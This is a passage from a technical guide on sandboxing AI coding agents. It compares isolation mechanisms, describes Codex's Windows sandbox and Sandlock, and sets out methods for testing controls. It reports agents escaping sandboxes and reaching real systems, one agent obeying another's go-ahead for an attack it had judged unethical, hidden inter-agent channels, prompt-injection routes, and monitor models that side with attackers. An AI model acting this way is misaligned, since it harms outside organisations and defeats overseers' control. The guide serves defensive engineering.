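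On macOS, both products use Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile of what a command may do, and the kernel enforces it. Some programs have trouble under Seatbelt. For example, command-line tools written in Go, such as GitHub's, may fail to verify security certificates.

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it with namespaces, control groups and usually a seccomp filter, but it still uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's system calls itself. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that claude.ai runs on the company's servers, where different customers' code must also be kept separate.

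A virtual machine runs its own kernel on virtual hardware provided by software called a hypervisor. Firecracker runs small virtual machines with very few virtual devices, which leaves less code to attack.

### How the mechanisms compare

The start-up times in this table come from Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, a paper about a sandbox that combines Landlock and seccomp.

| Mechanism | Shared with the host | Start-up | Compatibility | Consequence of a kernel flaw |
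|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp (Sandlock) | Kernel and file tree | 6 ms | Common build tools work once they can write temporary files | A flaw in the host's kernel can expose the whole computer |
| bubblewrap | Kernel and chosen directories | 30 ms | Most command-line tools work, but Docker doesn't | The same |
| Seatbelt | Kernel and file tree | No figure | Some tools fail | The same |
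| Docker container | Kernel and chosen directories | 300 ms | Someone must build an image with the right tools | The same |
| gVisor | Kernel, mostly through gVisor | 200 ms | Some build tools run slowly or fail | An attacker normally has to break gVisor first |
| Firecracker | Hardware, hypervisor and the host kernel beneath it | 100 ms | Needs an image and hardware support for virtualisation | A flaw in the guest's kernel exposes only the guest |

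Wang and Zheng benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker, so the other times are rough guides. Start-up time matters only if each command gets a new environment. In that case, by their measurements, start-up for 200 short commands would take about 53 seconds in total with Docker and just over one second with Sandlock. A developer can avoid most of Docker's delay by keeping one container open for the whole session, but files or processes left by one command can then affect the next.

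In the first four rows, the agent's code directly calls the same kernel that enforces the limits, so one serious kernel flaw can remove them all. With a virtual machine, an attacker who controls the guest's kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or the host. This extra layer is most useful when the code may be hostile and the host holds something valuable.

These mechanisms don't always work inside one another. Willison asked Claude Code on the web to test a tool for small virtual machines, but none started because the session was already running in a Firecracker virtual machine that didn't support running another inside it. Bubblewrap can also fail inside an unprivileged container. Claude Code has a weaker mode for this case, which lets sandboxed commands see information about the container's other processes. Anthropic advises using it only if the container already provides enough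 isolation.

### The Codex sandbox for Windows

Windows has no ready-made sandbox that suits a coding agent. Wiesen, who joined the Codex team in September 2025, describes three Windows features that OpenAI considered and rejected:

- AppContainer confines an app that can state in advance what it needs. It is a strong barrier, but Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else a task requires, so nobody can write that statement.
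- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop. It runs almost any software, but Codex has to work on the user's real files with the user's own tools. Windows Home doesn't include it.
- Mandatory Integrity Control gives processes and files trust levels, and a low-level process can't write to a higher-level file. Codex could have run at the low level in a workspace relabelled to match. However, every other low-level process on the computer could then have written there too.

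OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox. The first version had to work without administrator rights. Windows gives each user and group a security identifier, and each file has a list of the identifiers that may use it. The team created an identifier called "sandbox-write", which belongs to no real user, and gave it write access to the workspace and any other directories listed in the user's configuration. The team denied it access to the protected directories inside the workspace, such as ".git".

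Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. A token records a process's identity and rights, and this kind makes Windows check every write twice:

1. The user must have permission to write to the file.
2. At least one identifier on the token's restricted list must also have permission.

A command can change a source file in the workspace because both the user and "sandbox-write" have permission there, but it can't change the user's tax return in another folder, where only the user has permission. The restricted list also contains the current login session and "Everyone", the group of all users, so a folder that anyone may write to would presumably pass both checks, wherever it is.

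Network access was harder to control because setting up Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights. The first version instead changed the environment that commands ran in. It pointed web traffic at a proxy address that didn't work, made Git's remote connections fail, and placed dummy versions of two remote-access programs where the shell would find them first. This stopped many ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection.

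Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". It would not stop hostile code or harmless programs that don't read proxy settings. Claude Code's sandbox uses similar settings, but a program that ignores them has no other route to the network.

Even with administrator rights, the team couldn't write a firewall rule that covered only Codex's commands, because Windows can't match a rule to an identifier on a token's restricted list. A rule for the Codex program wouldn't cover the Git or Python processes it starts. A rule for Python would also block the user's own scripts, and a rule for the user's account would block all of the user's programs.

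The team solved this by running commands under separate accounts. With administrator approval, a setup program creates two local users:

- "CodexSandboxOffline", for which the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic.
- "CodexSandboxOnline", to which the block doesn't apply.

The setup program encrypts the two accounts' passwords and stores them where neither account can read them. Otherwise, an offline command might be able to log in to the online account. The sandbox still uses write-restricted tokens, so Windows checks each write twice.

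The setup program gives both accounts the broad read access described earlier, working in the background because changing so many permissions can be slow. Codex runs as the real user and couldn't reliably start a restricted process under another account, so it now starts a small "command runner" as the sandbox user. The runner then creates the restricted token and starts the command.

The finished design has a main program that needs no administrator rights, a setup program that does, the runner, and the command itself. The design changes permissions on the user's real disk, so setting or changing the rules can take a long time in a large workspace. To change the rules on macOS, Codex only has to generate a different Seatbelt profile. Wiesen reports no attack tests or timings, so the account doesn't show how secure or fast the design is.

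### Sandlock

Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng published in May 2026, needs no administrator rights, container image or namespaces. It handles two kinds of rule differently.

Some rules can be set before the command starts, such as which directories it may read. Sandlock turns these into Landlock rules and seccomp filters, which the kernel enforces on its own. Other decisions depend on what the program does, such as which address it connects to. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox, which can allow the call, refuse it, or carry it out for the program. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the call. It also refuses to start if the kernel lacks the Landlock features it needs, as kernels older than Linux 6.12 generally do.

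The supervisor has to prevent a program from changing a request after the check. For a network connection, it copies the address, checks the copy, and connects using that copy. When one program starts another, the supervisor can keep every process able to alter the arguments frozen while it reads them. Sandlock also looks up each permitted host name once, at the start, and keeps the result. This prevents DNS rebinding but rules out wildcard domains.

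As with Vercel's firewall, an application can tighten the rules while a command runs, for example by turning off the network when the test runner starts. Hostile code can rename a program, so recognising the test runner by name isn't a security boundary, and an application that waits for that name may turn off the network too late.

Sandlock can also hold a command's file changes in a separate area until the application accepts or discards them. It can't yet do the same for network requests.

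#### Separate stages for untrusted content

Stealing data through prompt injection usually requires an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. Some tasks may need all three, so a single sandbox can't always remove one. Sandlock lets a developer split the task into stages, each with its own limits, and pipe each stage's output to the next.

An agent that reads customers' emails and updates their orders through a web service could be split into two stages. The first would read an email with no network access and pass on an order number. The second would contact the web service without receiving the email. Instructions hidden in the email might make the first stage pick the wrong order, but that stage couldn't send the email anywhere itself.

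Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but doesn't control what it writes into the pipe. If the first stage passes on free text, that text may contain private data or instructions that mislead the second. A short field in a fixed format is much safer. The developer also has to find a workable way to divide the task into stages. If the first stage uses a cloud model, for instance, it needs a connection to the model's provider, so a simple "no network" rule can't apply to that stage.

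#### Overhead and limits

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core AMD processor and Linux 6.18. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a very short command, for a total of about 6. Docker took roughly 44 times as long.

Sandlock usually slows a program very little once it is running. The database program Redis handled about 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within normal variation. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its usual speed. When Sandlock's supervisor had to handle every network message, a typical round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. This delay matters little for an agent, because a call to a model takes at least a tenth of a second.

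There is less evidence for security. The researchers ran ten checks, such as whether a command could read a forbidden file, and all ten gave the intended result. This shows that the rules work in simple cases, but the researchers did not try to break out of the sandbox. Python, Node, make and pytest ran without changes once they had access to their temporary directories, and the researchers leave a wider compatibility study for later.

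Sandlock's memory limit counts the address space that a program requests, so a hostile program might find ways to exceed it. Wang and Zheng also say that Sandlock is not meant to protect against kernel flaws or deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. They recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code from several customers on one machine. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code, few enough for a serious audit, but its security also depends on the far larger Linux kernel.

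### What a process sandbox leaves outside

A process sandbox limits the commands that a harness starts inside it. The harness may do other work for the agent outside. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, these parts of Claude Code run outside the sandbox:

- The built-in file and web tools, which follow permission rules.
- Local tool servers, which are programs that offer the model extra tools through MCP.
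- Hooks, and plugins that run their own code.
- Language servers, which analyse source code, and small helpers such as the command that fills the status line.

When Claude controls the screen, it uses the user's real desktop, and the user approves each application it may use.

The model chooses the arguments it sends to tool servers. If a server offers a tool that runs scripts, a script that the sandbox would confine as a shell command can run there with the user's full access. IronClaw, a security-focused agent that Pirch and colleagues examined, has a similar gap. It runs its own tools in WebAssembly, a restricted environment for code, but not the tools it reaches through MCP servers.

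Codex covers slightly more. OpenAI's documentation says its sandbox applies to built-in file operations as well as to commands, but tool servers remain outside.

#### Services with wider rights

A sandboxed command can also act through a program outside the sandbox. Docker's command-line tool, for example, sends requests through a Unix socket to a background service, which usually has administrator rights. Anthropic warns that giving sandboxed commands access to this socket effectively gives them access to the host. The kernel still confines the command, but the Docker service runs outside the sandbox and can start a container that uses the host's files.

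macOS has a comparable channel called Apple Events, through which one application controls another. Claude Code blocks it by default. A user can open it to make certain tools work, such as those that log in through a browser, but sandboxed commands can then launch other applications outside the sandbox.

In WSL2, the Linux environment on Windows, a Linux command can start a Windows program by sending a request to Windows. Because the request goes through a Unix socket, Claude Code can block it only if the optional seccomp filter is installed. Teams that use WSL2 should require the filter.

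The safest approach is to leave these channels closed. If an agent needs Docker, a developer can put both the agent and a separate Docker service in a virtual machine. Docker's administrator rights then apply to the virtual machine and not to the developer's computer, unless someone has shared the computer's files with the virtual machine.

### Enclosing the commands or the whole agent

A developer can avoid many of these gaps by running the entire harness, along with its tool servers and hooks, inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic recommends this to anyone who wants one boundary around all of Claude Code. The company's ready-made development container is meant for agents that run unattended.

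Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four agents, each in its own virtual machine, and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container with restricted file and network access, stopped four of the five attacks on the agent's own files, settings and secrets. It was also the only one of the four agents to block requests to arbitrary websites.

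Eleven of the 16 attacks still worked against NemoClaw, including all five that crossed the boundaries between users, skills or stored memories. These were all inside the same container, so it couldn't isolate them from one another. If several people share an agent, each needs their own container or some other form of isolation within a shared one.

#### Why Anthropic moved the harness out

The first version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, including the agent loop, the part of the harness that calls the model and carries out its requests. No program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception to its limits. In Claude Code, by contrast, a prompt injection or a careless approval can lead the harness to run a command outside the sandbox.

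When Cowork's agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork couldn't respond at all if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop out, while the code that Claude executes stayed inside. Claude can now help a user diagnose a broken virtual machine. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security, because the machine still limits that code's access to files and the network.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were difficult to audit, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some had to work with programs on the user's computer, such as databases. Administrators now decide which servers to allow. Moving the servers gives up more protection than moving the loop, because a flawed tool server outside the virtual machine has the same access as the user.

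A virtual machine can also hide activity from a company's security staff. Cowork appears in their monitoring software as a single process, and the software can't inspect what happens inside it. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

#### Choosing a boundary

| | Only the commands inside | The whole agent inside |
|---|---|---|
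| File tools, hooks and local tool servers | Outside, with their own limits | Inside |
| Exceptions | The harness may grant them | Someone outside must change the boundary |
| If the sandbox breaks | The agent can still respond | The agent may stop working |
| Login for the model's provider | Can stay outside | Must be inside, or a proxy must add it |
| Use of the developer's own tools | Easy | Someone must install or share them |

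In November 2026, Willison described another way to sandbox only the commands. In an "external sandbox", the agent stays outside and sends its code to a separate sandbox server, which runs it. Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three such servers. They use different isolation methods but accept the same requests, so a developer can switch between them without changing the agent. They work with the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The sandbox confines only the code that the agent sends to the server, so the developer should also turn off the agent's ordinary shell tool.

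Sandboxing only the commands is a reasonable choice for a developer who watches the agent and needs the computer's usual tools. An unattended agent should normally run entirely inside a sandbox, with only the project's files and no personal keys. If the agent will run code from strangers, that sandbox should be a virtual machine. In Cowork, a user can also limit the damage inside the sandbox by sharing a folder as read-only, or by letting the agent change files but not delete them.

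### Whether sandboxes can hold highly capable models

All of these designs assume that the agent can't find and use a flaw in the software that confines it. According to Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. It did not escape from Firecracker in the time allowed, but the computer locked up.

The tester had asked the model to escape, so the result shows what the model can do, but not how often it would try. The result also comes from one developer's usual setup. Trail of Bits recommends purpose-built virtualisation that has few features, gets security updates quickly, runs for a limited time and provides a fresh environment for each job.

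In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) summed up the finding as "It won't work". That is true of the ordinary machine in the test, but the Firecracker result doesn't fully support it.

#### The two camps

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes the two sides of the wider dispute. The cryptographer Matthew Green published it in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of its research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many information-security specialists think the AI companies simply need better infrastructure, because engineers already know how to build sandboxes that work. Many alignment researchers think a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually get around any sandbox, so developers have to make sure its goals don't lead it to try.

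Green agrees with the security specialists that the companies haven't contained their agents properly. OpenAI staff saw an agent posting to an improvised message board in late May but didn't act until early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the server that supplied software packages. Even then, the team rebuilt the server without fixing a known kernel flaw. Green concludes that OpenAI had no security team with clear authority over training and evaluation, and that outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models or the infrastructure were to blame.

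The security researcher Thomas Ptacek goes further in a July remark that Willison quotes, saying that an openly available model from 2025, with a suitable harness, could have done the same in most networks. On this view, the breakout mainly shows that OpenAI's sandbox was weak. Ptacek states this as a belief, not a test result, and the later Trail of Bits test is evidence that newer models can also defeat a fairly standard virtual machine.

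#### The need for information

Green's main objection to relying on better sandboxes is that useful agents need information from outside. Green compares a perfect sandbox to a prison with strong walls and an open front gate. All traffic has to go through the gate, but someone still has to inspect it. Agents produce far too much data for people to read, so a second model must inspect it. The companies then have to trust that model, which brings back the alignment problem that the sandbox was supposed to avoid.

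There is some evidence that a warden can fail in this way. Analysts at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used GPT-5.6 Sol to review records of the Hugging Face attack. They noted that the model often adopted the attacking agent's point of view uncritically.

This objection is strongest for an agent that browses freely or trains in a realistic environment with hundreds of tools, and weaker for narrow work. Anthropic's git proxy, for example, can check which branch an agent is pushing to without calling a model. A build job that uses a fixed set of packages needs very little traffic, and ordinary code can check most of it. Such checks don't help much when a permitted message is harmful because of what it means.

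#### Obedient agents

Green worries more about agents that follow instructions from the wrong person. During the OpenAI incident, one agent judged an attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical", then changed course when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Agents in separate sandboxes also left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and these changed what the recipients did.

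Personal agents could pass instructions along in the same way through email, chat and shared documents. Green expects this to lead eventually to a worm, a malicious message that makes each agent send it on to others. It could spread without any agent leaving its sandbox. Meta's personal agent, Muse, runs in a container, keeps passwords away from the model and checks actions outside the sandbox, but Green predicts that even this design will be hit. As of September, Green knew of no such worm outside research.

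CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, points out that a sandbox can control whether an agent can reach a booking service, but not whose bookings it may change. The service has to check that separately, much as a database has to check which customer's rows a query may return.

Sandboxes are still worth using. In August, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. According to Willison, Claude detected the malicious program in a few runs and tried to stop it, but the model reviewing Claude's commands blocked the attempt. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, with limited network access and no personal keys.

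A sandbox limits the damage from planted instructions and ordinary mistakes, which for most companies are a more immediate risk than an agent that discovers new flaws in a hypervisor. A laboratory that tests models for hacking ability also needs a minimal virtual machine on a separate computer with no valuable credentials, and people with the authority to stop the test.

Either kind of organisation should also look for places where one agent can write what another will read. Giving each agent its own package store, or making a shared one read-only, closes the channel that OpenAI's agents used. Email is harder to close off, because an assistant that handles it has to read messages from strangers and send replies.

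## Testing whether the controls hold

An agent can run unrestricted even when its rules are correct, for example because a required program is missing and the sandbox never started. Reading the settings file won't reveal this, so someone has to safely attempt a forbidden action and check whether it takes effect.

### A test plan

Suppose a team allows its agent to write only in one workspace and to contact only the company's package mirror. The team could test these limits in the following order, on a disposable machine with no real credentials:

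1. List the effects to prevent and every route by which the agent could cause each one. A file outside the workspace could change through a shell command, a built-in file tool, a local tool server, a hook, or a command that the settings exclude from the sandbox.
2. For each rule, write cases that it should permit, cases that it should forbid, and malformed cases that the checker may be unable to interpret.
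3. Put harmless targets where the agent shouldn't reach, such as an empty file, a made-up key and a web server that the team owns.
4. Run each forbidden case once with the control off. If it fails even then, something else is stopping it, and the case can't test the control.
5. Turn the control on and run all the cases from inside the agent's own process, through every route on the list.
6. Record the harness's verdict, then check from outside the sandbox what happened on the machine.
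7. Break parts of the control and run the forbidden cases again.
8. Replay ordinary work and count the harmless actions that the control blocks.

The table gives examples for step 2, with the evidence that step 6 needs.

| Rule | Permitted | Forbidden | Malformed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write only in the workspace | Create a file there | Create an empty file in a neighbouring test directory | A path whose links form a loop | The contents of both directories |
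| Contact only the package mirror | Download a known package | Contact the team's test server | An address with no valid host | The test server's log |
| Run only the project's tests | Run the tests | Run a harmless program that isn't on the list | A line with an unclosed quotation mark | The operating system's record of started programs |
| Read only the current customer's orders | Fetch one of them | Ask for an invented customer's order | A customer number that isn't a number | The rows that the database returned |

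A malformed test case should end in a refusal or a request for approval. The evidence matters because a verdict can be wrong about what an action did. For example, a command may change a file before it reports an error, and a request that times out may already have delivered its data.

If several controls cover one route, the team should also test each one alone, since a working control can hide a broken one. For *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026), Red Hat ran the same coding agent in a small virtual machine, in a sandbox that filters network traffic, and in both together. It expected the virtual machine to contain attacks on the kernel but not data theft, and the network filter to do the reverse.

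### Claude Code's own check

Anthropic's documentation includes a short check for Claude Code's sandbox. The user asks Claude to run several probe commands, one of which tries to create an empty file named "sandbox-probe" in the home directory. This should fail with the default settings and a workspace other than the home directory. If Claude asks to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, the user should decline. The "/sandbox" command then shows whether the sandbox is on and whether its required programs are installed.

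The user has to ask Claude to run the probe because, as Anthropic warns, commands typed at Claude Code's "!" prompt usually run outside the sandbox. Someone who types the probe there will probably see the file appear and conclude that the sandbox is broken, even though the command never ran inside it. Before version 2.1.260, turning off unsandboxed retries put typed commands inside the sandbox in every session, but now it does so only in some.

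A probe that creates its file also needs checking, because some settings let Claude retry outside the sandbox without a prompt, as described earlier. The file may exist even though the sandbox blocked the first attempt. The tester can read the record of both attempts or turn retries off before the test.

If the model refuses to run a probe, the sandbox remains untested. A team that builds its own harness can avoid this by temporarily replacing the model with a small program that issues fixed tool calls. The harness handles those calls as it would the model's, so the result doesn't depend on the model's training or on variation between its runs.

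The documented check covers only shell commands, so the file and web tools need separate tests. Any command excluded from the sandbox also needs one. Anthropic suggests confirming which commands an exclusion covers by switching to Manual mode and asking Claude to run a matching command that changes something. The approval prompt for an excluded command is titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)".

### Comparing the checker with the executor

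Several failures described earlier arose because the checker and the executor (the program that acts on the input) interpreted an input differently. A comparison test, like the one Li ran on shell commands, looks for this directly. The tester gives the same input to the checker and the executor, then compares the results:

- For a URL, the host that the checker extracted and the host that the program contacted.
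- For a path, the file that the checker approved and the file that the operating system opened, identified by the file system's own number for it.
- For a shell command, the programs that the checker found and the programs that started.
- For a database query, the tables that the parser listed and the tables that the database used.

Any difference between how the checker and the executor interpret an input is a fault, even if that input is harmless. Nobody has to work out the correct interpretation in advance, so a computer can compare far more inputs than a person could label. The executor should run in a disposable container that can reach only test servers, because some inputs will trigger actions that the checker missed.

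The tester has to run the comparison at every place where the software makes the check. vLLM's developers fixed a disagreement between two URL parsers in one loading function but not in another, and a comparison test on both functions would probably have caught the omission. The method can't detect an error that the checker and the executor share, such as a bug in a library they both use.

A program can generate the test inputs. Good generators assemble valid pieces, such as directory names, links and quotation marks, and then change some of them, because a parser would immediately reject most text that was completely random. The tester states a property that should always hold, for example that no approved path opens a file outside the workspace, and the program searches for an input that violates it. When it finds one, it can remove the parts that aren't needed to cause the failure. The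 team then keeps the shortened case as a permanent test.

To test rules that depend on earlier actions, the generator has to produce sequences of actions, like the chains of file operations that Tether's developers generated. It will still miss faults that involve features its author left out. For example, a path generator that never creates hard links can't find a fault involving them, however long it runs.

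### Breaking the control on purpose

A control that works normally may disappear when one of its parts fails. Fault tests look for this:

- Stop the proxy before a command starts, and again in the middle of a download. Both connections should fail. If either succeeds, the sandbox has left another route open.
- Remove a program that the sandbox needs, then restart the harness, since Claude Code checks for these programs only at startup. With the fail-closed setting described earlier, it should exit.
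- Make the reviewing model unavailable, or have it return an answer that the harness can't parse. The action should not run.
- Damage the rules file. The harness should refuse to start, or keep using the last valid rules and warn someone.

The test server must stay reachable from the host during the proxy test. If the tester disconnects the whole machine, every connection fails whether or not the sandbox works.

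The mechanism for stopping an agent also needs testing. In September, Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reported on an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox. OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room. Control Room blocks a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report. For frontier research, a failure of Control Room also triggers the stop.

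The 35-second count starts at the order, so it excludes the time people take to notice an alert and decide what to do. A realistic drill would measure the time from the forbidden action to the agent's last output, at night as well as during working hours.

### How much a clean result proves

A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input every time, so running one test case 300 times provides no more information than running it once. Statistics are useful when the test cases are a random sample of the inputs that matter, or when a model behaves differently from run to run.

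Suppose a forbidden action succeeds with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean trials, the bound p is 0.99%, which 3/n approximates as 1%. If the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such 300-trial tests would come out clean. The bound doesn't mean that the failure rate is 1%, or that the control is 99% safe in general.

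| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 22% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A 1% failure rate may still be too high. At that rate, an agent that attempts 100 forbidden actions has a 63% chance of completing at least one. If the 300 trials produce one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%, though the sensible response is to fix the cause and restart the count.

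Trials are often less independent than they look. If a tester writes ten attacks and makes 30 small variations of each, the variations may all fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as ten, and the upper bound on the attack success rate is 26%.

The calculation also assumes that future attempts will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker who adapts will look for inputs that work and then use only those. If one input in 10,000 gets through, 300 random trials will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it once can reuse it successfully every time. A better test for this kind of attack is to give a skilled person or a strong model the control's design, plenty of time and permission to keep trying. If they can't get through, that is some evidence that the control is strong, although it can't be expressed as a percentage.

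### Counting wrongful refusals

A control that refuses everything would pass all the tests so far. To measure how much a control disrupts ordinary work, a team can save a few weeks of ordinary tool calls, remove any secrets, and replay them under the new rules. Simple rule checks need only the text of each call, but testing a sandbox requires running the commands. It is best to run them on a copy of the project as it was when the calls were first made, because a command may depend on files that earlier commands created.

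The team should count refusals, approval prompts and commands that start and then fail separately. A prompt delays work by a few seconds, while a command that fails with a misleading network error may delay it by an hour. The team also has to check whether each refused call was harmless, since past work may include mistakes that the new rule should block.

If the rules block 2% of harmless calls and a task needs 50 such calls, about 64% of tasks will be interrupted at least once, assuming the interruptions are independent. In practice they cluster. The rate can also vary greatly with an agent's habits, as ShellPlan's uneven results on recorded sessions showed, so a team should replay its own sessions rather than rely on a published average.

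The count also helps predict whether people will keep the control. If the control hinders developers on most tasks, they will ask for a broad exception, which may do more harm than a slightly looser rule would have.

### Tests of the boundary

A boundary test checks what a program can do from inside the sandbox, regardless of which model wrote it. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) built *SandboxEval*, a suite of hand-written test programs for systems that run code written by language models. The programs try to obtain sensitive information, alter the file system, communicate externally or perform other dangerous operations. The researchers ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source system for evaluating AI models. The results accurately described the limits Dyff placed on a model instructed to write malicious code.

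Fixed programs of this kind take few resources to run after every change, and they don't depend on a model following instructions. But they can find only the weaknesses their programmers thought of. To look for others, a tester can instruct a capable model to try to escape the sandbox.

Testing a sandbox safely requires a second boundary around it. The UK government's AI Security Institute created SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether agents can break out of containers. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes is still isolated from real systems.

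#### Escape's container study

The security company Escape published a study of this kind in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) is a sponsored article by Arnaud Fanthomme, a research scientist at Escape. Escape put agents in eleven containers. Nine were misconfigured, with flaws such as excessive privileges or access to the Docker service. The other two, an ordinary hardened container and one that used gVisor, had no known weakness.

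Each agent had to read a file on the host. It was told that the exercise was authorised and that it would have to leave the container, but not which weakness the container had. The file held a random string that changed with every run, and an attempt counted as a success only if the string appeared in output that the agent had read. This is a good way to confirm an effect, because an agent can't succeed by merely claiming to have escaped.

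Escape ran four Claude models, for 63 runs in total, with a budget of $2 for each attempt:

| Containers | Result |
|---|---|
| Eight misconfigured containers | Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from all eight, and Haiku from five |
| A ninth, with a subtler fault | Only Opus 5.5 escaped |
| Two hardened containers | No model escaped |

Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped each of the five easiest containers on its first try, in under four minutes and for less than 30 cents.

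The prompt was the same throughout, so the difference between the containers is convincing evidence that configuration matters. The evidence that the hardened containers hold is weaker. Judging by the run counts, the models made only about 12 attempts on the two together, which gives an upper bound of 22% on their success rate even if the attempts were independent. The budget was also small, and none of the four models was specialised for hacking, as the one in the Trail of Bits test was. Escape's result is a good reason to correct known misconfigurations first, but a laboratory with a more capable model would need a much harder test.

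### Tests of the model's conduct

An agent can do serious damage without crossing any boundary, so its conduct needs a separate test. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, built 716 tasks in Docker containers that held realistic projects with source code, settings and git history. Each task combined a reasonable request with one of three hazards:

- A project file or a tool's output contained malicious instructions.
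- Nobody was attacking, but the agent could choose a needlessly risky method, such as resetting a whole database instead of making one targeted change.
- A note or setting in the project indicated that the requested action would be unsafe there.

The researchers judged the whole run by its commands and the changes in the workspace, so a run could count as a violation even if its final message was harmless. It counted as one if the model carried out or recommended an unsafe action specific to the task, or if the workspace showed a harmful change.

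All 13 models had harmful violation rates above 54%, and the highest safe completion rate was 31.0%. One of the models, GPT-5.4, had an attack success rate of 0.0% in two earlier prompt-injection benchmarks. Those scores evidently didn't predict its behavior in a project full of hazards.

Every SABER task contains a trap, so the 54% doesn't estimate how often agents cause harm in daily use. The tasks also overlap somewhat, because 261 of them come from expanded templates. Newer models have replaced some of those tested. The benchmark excludes attacks on the host by design, so it can't replace a test of the boundary.

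Tests of how a model behaves should also count the safe requests it refuses. Before building SABER, Hu and colleagues ran the models on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 32.2% of the safe requests and GPT-5.4 with 53.6%. The researchers suspect that some of the models' low rates of harm on other benchmarks came from refusing too much.

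#### An open connection that was intentional

In July 2026, UK AISI ran an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. It had given them internet access so they could fetch tools, and had turned off the providers' cybersecurity filters. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions outside the simulation. In an August 4 statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed two of these actions to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both used real external accounts and services, and the more elaborate one failed.

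UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm and no model that had escaped its sandbox, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). A boundary test would have passed, because the internet connection was supposed to be open. The prompt named the systems that were out of bounds but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. A rehearsal with imitation outside services might have revealed the problem without involving real ones.

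### Evaluation environments that were left open

Other incidents that summer began with plain configuration errors. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The exercises took place in environments run by Irregular, a security-testing company. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

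In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, software it had published ran on 15 real systems. In the third, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped. OpenAI's August 4 statement described a similar incident from Irregular's environment, in which a model broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular.

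Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic states that its three incidents involved three different scenarios. If Anthropic is right, the open connection was a fault in a setup the scenarios shared, and checking one scenario would not have been enough.

Ordinary use was very unlikely to reveal the fault. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 300 ordinary runs would have had roughly a 1.3% chance of including at least one. Trying to contact a test server from inside the environment would have exposed the open connection immediately. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have helped.

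Its repairs go further than closing the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test its models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

- Use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify its configuration before every evaluation.
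- Have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model should stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that face an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it.
- Write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false.
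- Monitor each run, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

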